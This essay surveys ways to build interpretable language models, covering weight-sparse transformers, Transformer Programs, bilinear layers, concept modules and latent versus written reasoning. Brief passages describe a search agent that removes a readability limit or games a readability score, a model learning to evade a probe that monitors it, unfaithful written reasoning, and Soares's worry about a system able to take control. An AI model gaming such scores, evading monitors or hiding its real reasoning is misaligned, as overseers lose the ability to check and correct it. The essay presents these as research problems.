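Even if most neurons in a trained network are readable, someone still has to work out how they fit together. A designer can make that job easier by choosing an architecture that restricts what training can produce. Most restrictions studied so far make a network less accurate or increase the compute needed to train it, by anything from a few percent to a factor of 1,000.

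### Design and search

In the essay *Search versus design* (2020), Alex Flint contrasts two ways of engineering. In design, people alternate between building something and reorganising it into parts they can describe. Flint uses the term "abstraction layer" for a part together with a simple, accurate description of it. For example, a programmer who uses a database needs to know that one command adds a row and another returns it, but not which bits change in memory. In search, people write down an objective, try many candidates and keep whichever scores best, whether or not it is easy to describe.

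Flint gives the example of someone who needs a program to sort whole numbers but knows no sorting algorithm, and who expects a single wrong output to kill many people. Training a network looks attractive because the right answers are easy to define and examples are unlimited. But even if the network passes every test, the tests only cover lists up to some length and numbers up to some size, which leaves infinitely many cases untested. Flint would not trust the network without taking it apart and working out what each piece did. A program written by hand is already divided into pieces. If each step puts one more number in its place without disturbing those already sorted, the program works for lists of every length.

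Reading a transformer's code doesn't solve this problem, because the code is the same whether the trained network sorts numbers or translates English. Only the weights determine which information each attention head moves.

Flint adds that comprehensible programs are a tiny fraction of all valid programs, and that the same presumably holds for settings of the weights. Even if training started from a comprehensible setting, nearly every step would lead away from it. This may be too pessimistic, because it treats the direction of training as unrelated to readability. Gradient descent found the tidy rotation method for modular addition even though readability was not a training goal.

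Explanations added later can also fail to describe how a network works. Flint discusses work by Mike Wu and colleagues, who trained networks for medical diagnosis so that a decision tree would approximate their outputs. The tree agreed with the network on 85 to 90% of test cases. But the network didn't work like a tree internally, so the tree couldn't explain the remaining cases, where an explanation would have been most useful.

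### Fewer connections, fewer active neurons

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make transformers' mechanisms tidier by removing most of their connections. They trained the models on Python code and, after each training step, kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the share they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many places.

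They then wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could while still reaching a target loss. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same loss on general code. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the network did depend on it.

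The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark to write.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one square bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the text so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. If the threshold were 0.15, two opening brackets among 10 tokens would average 0.2 and the model would close both, but two among 40 tokens would average 0.05 and it would close only one. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake, and the complete model did make it. Dense models of similar ability made it too, which suggests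 that a readable model can help people find faults in an unreadable one.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce competitive models, and they found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As an alternative, in work they describe as preliminary, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activity of each layer from one to the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark.

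A model could have clean circuits for a few chosen tasks and still have a lot of disorder elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore sampled single weights from the fully connected layers and tested them on general text. They set each weight to zero, collected the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function to identify such places. On new text, they restored the weight only at the places the function identified, which should repair most of the damage, and separately only at the other places, which should repair very little.

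In a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the nonzero weights had short descriptions that reliably worked. In another sparse model the figure was 9.6%, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture. Sparsity helps, and about a quarter of the weights with large effects had such descriptions, but most of the remaining weights still lack them.

A designer can also limit how many neurons are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each fully connected layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active pass on their values. They had a language model describe each of 100 neurons and then use the description to tell text that activated the neuron from text that didn't. The language model was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same validation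 loss, 66.7% for a dense model of the same width, and 50% for guessing.

To be this readable, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model with the same loss. Making an already sparse model sparser takes less extra width. By the fitted formula of Korznikov and colleagues, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. They also looked for small circuits behind single predictions, and found that 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability after the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". These stories use very simple language, so it is uncertain whether eight active neurons per layer could handle ordinary text at a practical width.

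### Networks that convert to programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted a transformer so that software can translate it into Python after training. The residual stream holds a fixed set of named variables instead of mixing all its information together. An attention head reads chosen variables, applies a matching rule, and writes its result to a new variable. Some heads copy a value from one matching position, and others count the matches. The fully connected layers become lookup tables.

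One of these networks learned to continue sequences such as a, 1, b, 2, b, 2, a, where the answer is the number that followed the same letter earlier. At each position, the first head records the previous symbol, so the position with the 1 also stores "a". The second head starts from the final "a", finds a number stored with "a", and copies it.

Choosing variables and rules is a discrete problem, so Friedman and colleagues relaxed it with Gumbel-softmax, slowly lowered the temperature, and kept the most probable options. The resulting programs got over 99% of symbols right on five of seven small tasks, including sorting. One sorting program was about 300 lines long and used a collection of tricks. For example, one of its heads checks for a 1 when filling the first two positions and makes a 1 more likely there, then does the same with a 4 for the next few positions. A reader can see from the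 code that this isn't a general way to sort. In Flint's example, that would be enough to reject the program, which is useful even if the reader doesn't yet have a better one.

Standard transformers did better than the programs on most of the tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. The programs beat a standard transformer at finding names in news articles, scoring 76.1 against 70.5 on a measure that penalizes both missed names and false alarms. Friedman and colleagues mostly blame the training method for the failures, because a person can write a perfect program in the same restricted form for many of the tasks.

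In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) found that scores for single symbols had made the programs look better than they were. Their best addition program got 75% of the symbols right but only 3% of the complete answers. Changing the training examples and using a larger network raised the share of correct complete answers to 76%. Rounding the network's soft choices to extract a program also did a lot of harm, as rounding does in DARTS. At one point in training, an addition network got 90.5% of answers right before rounding, while the program extracted from it got 14.2%.

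Another program had to count how often each value appears in its input. It scored 100% on the test set but failed when the input was seven copies of 4. Its code shows that it counts seven correctly but then picks the most likely label from a list that stops at six, because no training example had needed a seven. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks. All five were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values drawn from six symbols. Reading the code explained the fault, but checking every input showed that the retrained networks were correct, and such a check is possible only when there are few inputs. Of five networks trained to sort lists of up to six numbers, only one passed the same kind of check.

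Longer programs are harder to follow, and the ones that rank values by frequency have over 2,000 lines. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one of them answered 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a step that correctly counts four 4s. The program's learned weights then use that count to lower the score of the answer 3 by 8.6 and the score of the answer 4 by only 1.4, which puts 4 ahead. They could explain this error but didn't work out the full ranking method. People can therefore follow every step of a program without having one of Flint's simple and accurate accounts of it.

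The restrictions may not always be necessary. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts simple programs from transformers trained on single artificial tasks, and often finds them in networks that also handle inputs longer than those in training. It is not yet known whether language models contain similar programs for their many tasks. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts readable programs from a specially built "Discrete Transformer".

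### Layers that algebra can take apart

A much milder change is to remove the activation function from a gated layer such as SwiGLU. The resulting bilinear layer computes $(Wx) \otimes (Vx)$, so every output is a sum of products of pairs of inputs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use the fact that any such sum can be rewritten as

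$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern of inputs, $v_i \cdot x$ measures how strongly the input $x$ matches it, and $\lambda_i$ is the pattern's importance. The patterns are perpendicular, so each contributes separately. People can compute them from the weights without running the network on any data.

For example, suppose a layer outputs $x_1x_2$, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. This equals

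$$\tfrac{1}{4}(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1-x_2)^2$$

When only one input is on, the terms are 1/4 and −1/4, so they cancel. When both are on, the terms are 1 and 0. Pearce and colleagues found nearly this arrangement in a small language model. One output became active when a negation such as "not" coincided with an expectation of negative words, and it then made words such as "good" more likely. Two patterns, with importances of 0.62 and −0.66, dominated this output. Values computed from those two alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the output's true activity, so they capture the main idea but leave out a lot.

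In a network that classified handwritten digits, the leading patterns for a 5 showed its top stroke and its lower part. Networks trained without added noise also had patterns that picked out odd pixels near the edge, a sign of overfitting. Pearce and colleagues used these patterns to construct, from the weights alone, changes to the border pixels that made the network misclassify digits.

Using bilinear layers instead of SwiGLU raises the loss only slightly. In models of about 30 million weights, the SwiGLU model needed 6% fewer passes through the data to reach the bilinear model's loss. With equal training time, the two models' losses were 1.336 and 1.337. Converting an existing model with 1.1 billion weights raised its loss by about 0.05 after a short period of further training.

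But the method takes apart only one layer at a time. Two bilinear layers in a row can produce products of four inputs, and ten can produce products of 1,024, so a person couldn't list the combined patterns of a deep network. In deeper models, Pearce and colleagues also needed a separately trained model, called a sparse autoencoder, to supply meaningful outputs to analyse. Each pattern also may not have a single meaning.

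### Built-in names for concepts

A designer can also decide in advance what some of the internal quantities should mean. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. A module between the transformer and its output layer contains a library of over 33,000 named concepts and an unnamed channel for whatever the library misses. The score of each possible word is exactly the sum of the contributions from the library and the channel. Someone who dislikes an output can see which concepts contributed most, turn one of them down and run the model again without retraining it.

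To train the module, Madsen and colleagues had to build software that labelled over a trillion tokens of text with concepts. They report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. They also trained models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of compute, and found a small penalty that didn't grow with compute. Larger models relied more on the named concepts. If larger models simply did better by ignoring the concepts, one would expect them to rely on them less.

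The exact sum covers only the last step. The transformer underneath still computes which concepts are active with ordinary dense weights. If it activates the concept "high risk" for a loan application, the module can show that this concept drove the answer, but not how the transformer computed that the concept applied.

### Reasoning in text or in internal states

Language models often write out intermediate steps before answering. A transformer computes thousands of numbers to choose each token, then feeds that token back into its first layer. It can look up some of what it computed for earlier tokens, but only the chosen token carries information from the last layer back to the first. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. A designer can instead feed back the last layer's whole internal state, which can hold 65,536 bits if it consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits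 each.

Each step takes one pass through the network whether the model reasons in written tokens or internal states, so internal states are faster only if they need fewer steps. They might, because a state can represent several possibilities at once, while a token represents only one. Internal states are also continuous, so gradient descent can adjust the whole chain of reasoning from the error in the final answer. With written tokens, training needs either examples of good reasoning or noisy gradient estimates like those used for other discrete choices. But a model can train on all positions of an existing text in parallel, whereas it has to compute internal states one after another.

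Internal reasoning is, in effect, a relaxation that is never rounded to words, so people can't read it. They can read written reasoning, but Madsen and colleagues warn that it may give a plausible reason unconnected to the computation that produced the answer. Written reasoning should be trusted more when the model needs it to reach the answer. Suppose a transformer playing the shell game has 30 layers and can follow one swap per layer. It can't follow 100 swaps in one pass, so it has to write down positions along the way, and changing one of them should change the final answer. With two swaps, it can work out the answer before writing anything, so the written steps may have no effect on it.

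This suggests testing whether the answer changes when someone edits the written reasoning. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on the text. Even if it changes, the model may be using the words differently from how a reader understands them, and training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to prevent this. Written reasoning is therefore imperfect evidence about a model, but if a designer replaces it with internal states, people have to rely on the methods above, which are least developed for large models.

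### Whether readable structure can compete and last

Of the structures in these studies, bilinear layers and the concept module sacrifice the least efficiency or accuracy, but they also explain the least of a network's computation. Weight-sparse transformers and Transformer Programs expose the whole computation, but are far less efficient or accurate than ordinary networks. A company that used them would lose to one that didn't, unless its customers or the law required readable models. Flint also worries about this, and expects strong economic pressure to deploy systems that work but that nobody has grounds to trust.

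The statistician Cynthia Rudin denies that the trade-off is necessary. As Flint recounts the argument, a finite dataset can't single out one best model, so many models have nearly the same accuracy, and some of these are probably interpretable. Finding them is hard, but the research only has to be done once. Rudin's own examples are short lists of rules, such as one that predicts rearrest from age, sex and earlier offences. Transformer Programs gives the argument some support, since perfect programs exist for many of the tasks but training fails to find them. But nobody knows whether a readable model as good as a modern language model exists.

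Further search can remove a readable structure, even one that is practical to use. If a program or a language-model agent keeps every edit that lowers the validation loss, it will drop a limit on the number of connections as soon as it tries doing so, because the limit raises the loss. People can prevent the agent from editing the limit, as *autoresearch* does with the scoring code, or they can include readability in the score. If they score readability, the search may raise the measured value by moving computation to parts of the model that the measure doesn't cover, such as the unnamed channel in a model with named concepts.

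### Shaping what training learns

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes leaving the architecture general and intervening in training. Its example is text in which someone solves arithmetic problems while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on this text teaches a model to do both. Interpretability tools can split each example's weight update into labelled parts, such as arithmetic, pirate speech and encouraging language. People, or a language model following written principles, could then choose which parts the model learns.

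Deleting the unwanted part of the gradient doesn't stop a model from learning the unwanted behavior. Suppose a model's tendency to talk like a pirate is $u + v$ and the data push this sum towards 1. If someone blocks every change to $u$, gradient descent changes $v$ until the sum reaches 1. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that don't work against gradient descent. In one experiment, it used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect made-up facts and supply the reward for further training. If the probe read the activity of the model being trained, the model could learn to avoid detection, so Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy. It reports that this reduced the made-up facts and that the probe still worked on the trained model.

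This is partly an answer to *The Bitter Lesson*. Goodfire says its approach spends more computation on backpropagation, which is as general as any method, rather than writing human knowledge into the network. That seems a fair description of the mechanism, though somebody still decides what the model should learn. Goodfire also says that current techniques handle only fairly simple behaviours, and that tools used to guide training are less trustworthy as an independent check afterwards. It suggests training with tools that need little computation and testing with different, more thorough ones, but concedes that the two sets might share assumptions and so miss the same things.

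The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a different reason to watch training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, points out that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, no analysis of the finished network would work. ARC plans to record each piece of structure as training adds it, then use the record to estimate how often the model will fail catastrophically, including in ways that never appear in tests. ARC can already estimate the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than by running them on random inputs. It doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of structure that training has added.

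### Whether understanding helps safety first

Nate Soares, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), raises an objection that applies to all of this work. Soares expects that understanding a language model in detail would reveal a mess of coincidences and makeshift fixes. Sorting these out would help people direct the model towards the goals they intend, but would also make it faster and more reliable. Soares guesses that the big gains in ability would come first, because an architecture's inefficiencies are easier to see than a system's real goals.

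In a small example from the work on Transformer Programs, Lee and colleagues read a program, found out why it couldn't answer seven, and trained better ones. This made the network both more trustworthy and more capable. Goodfire likewise expects its methods to help models learn from fewer examples.

However, the largest improvements in architecture so far came without this kind of understanding, and SwiGLU also spread without an explanation. If trial and error already makes models more capable, understanding their internals may help capability less than it helps safety, where trial and error is dangerous. Soares's prediction about the order of the gains and the hope that safety will benefit first are both still guesses.

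A commenter on the essay questioned whether the two can be separated. People sometimes cite the Wright brothers as engineers who solved steering before they added power. In the commenter's account, the brothers first worked hard on making better gliders, collecting their own measurements when the published ones proved wrong, and solved steering quickly once they had a glider good enough to practise on. The comparison fails if the first serious failure is too large to learn from. Soares expects such a failure from a system powerful enough to take control, because no laboratory test would have fully reproduced a real opportunity to do so.
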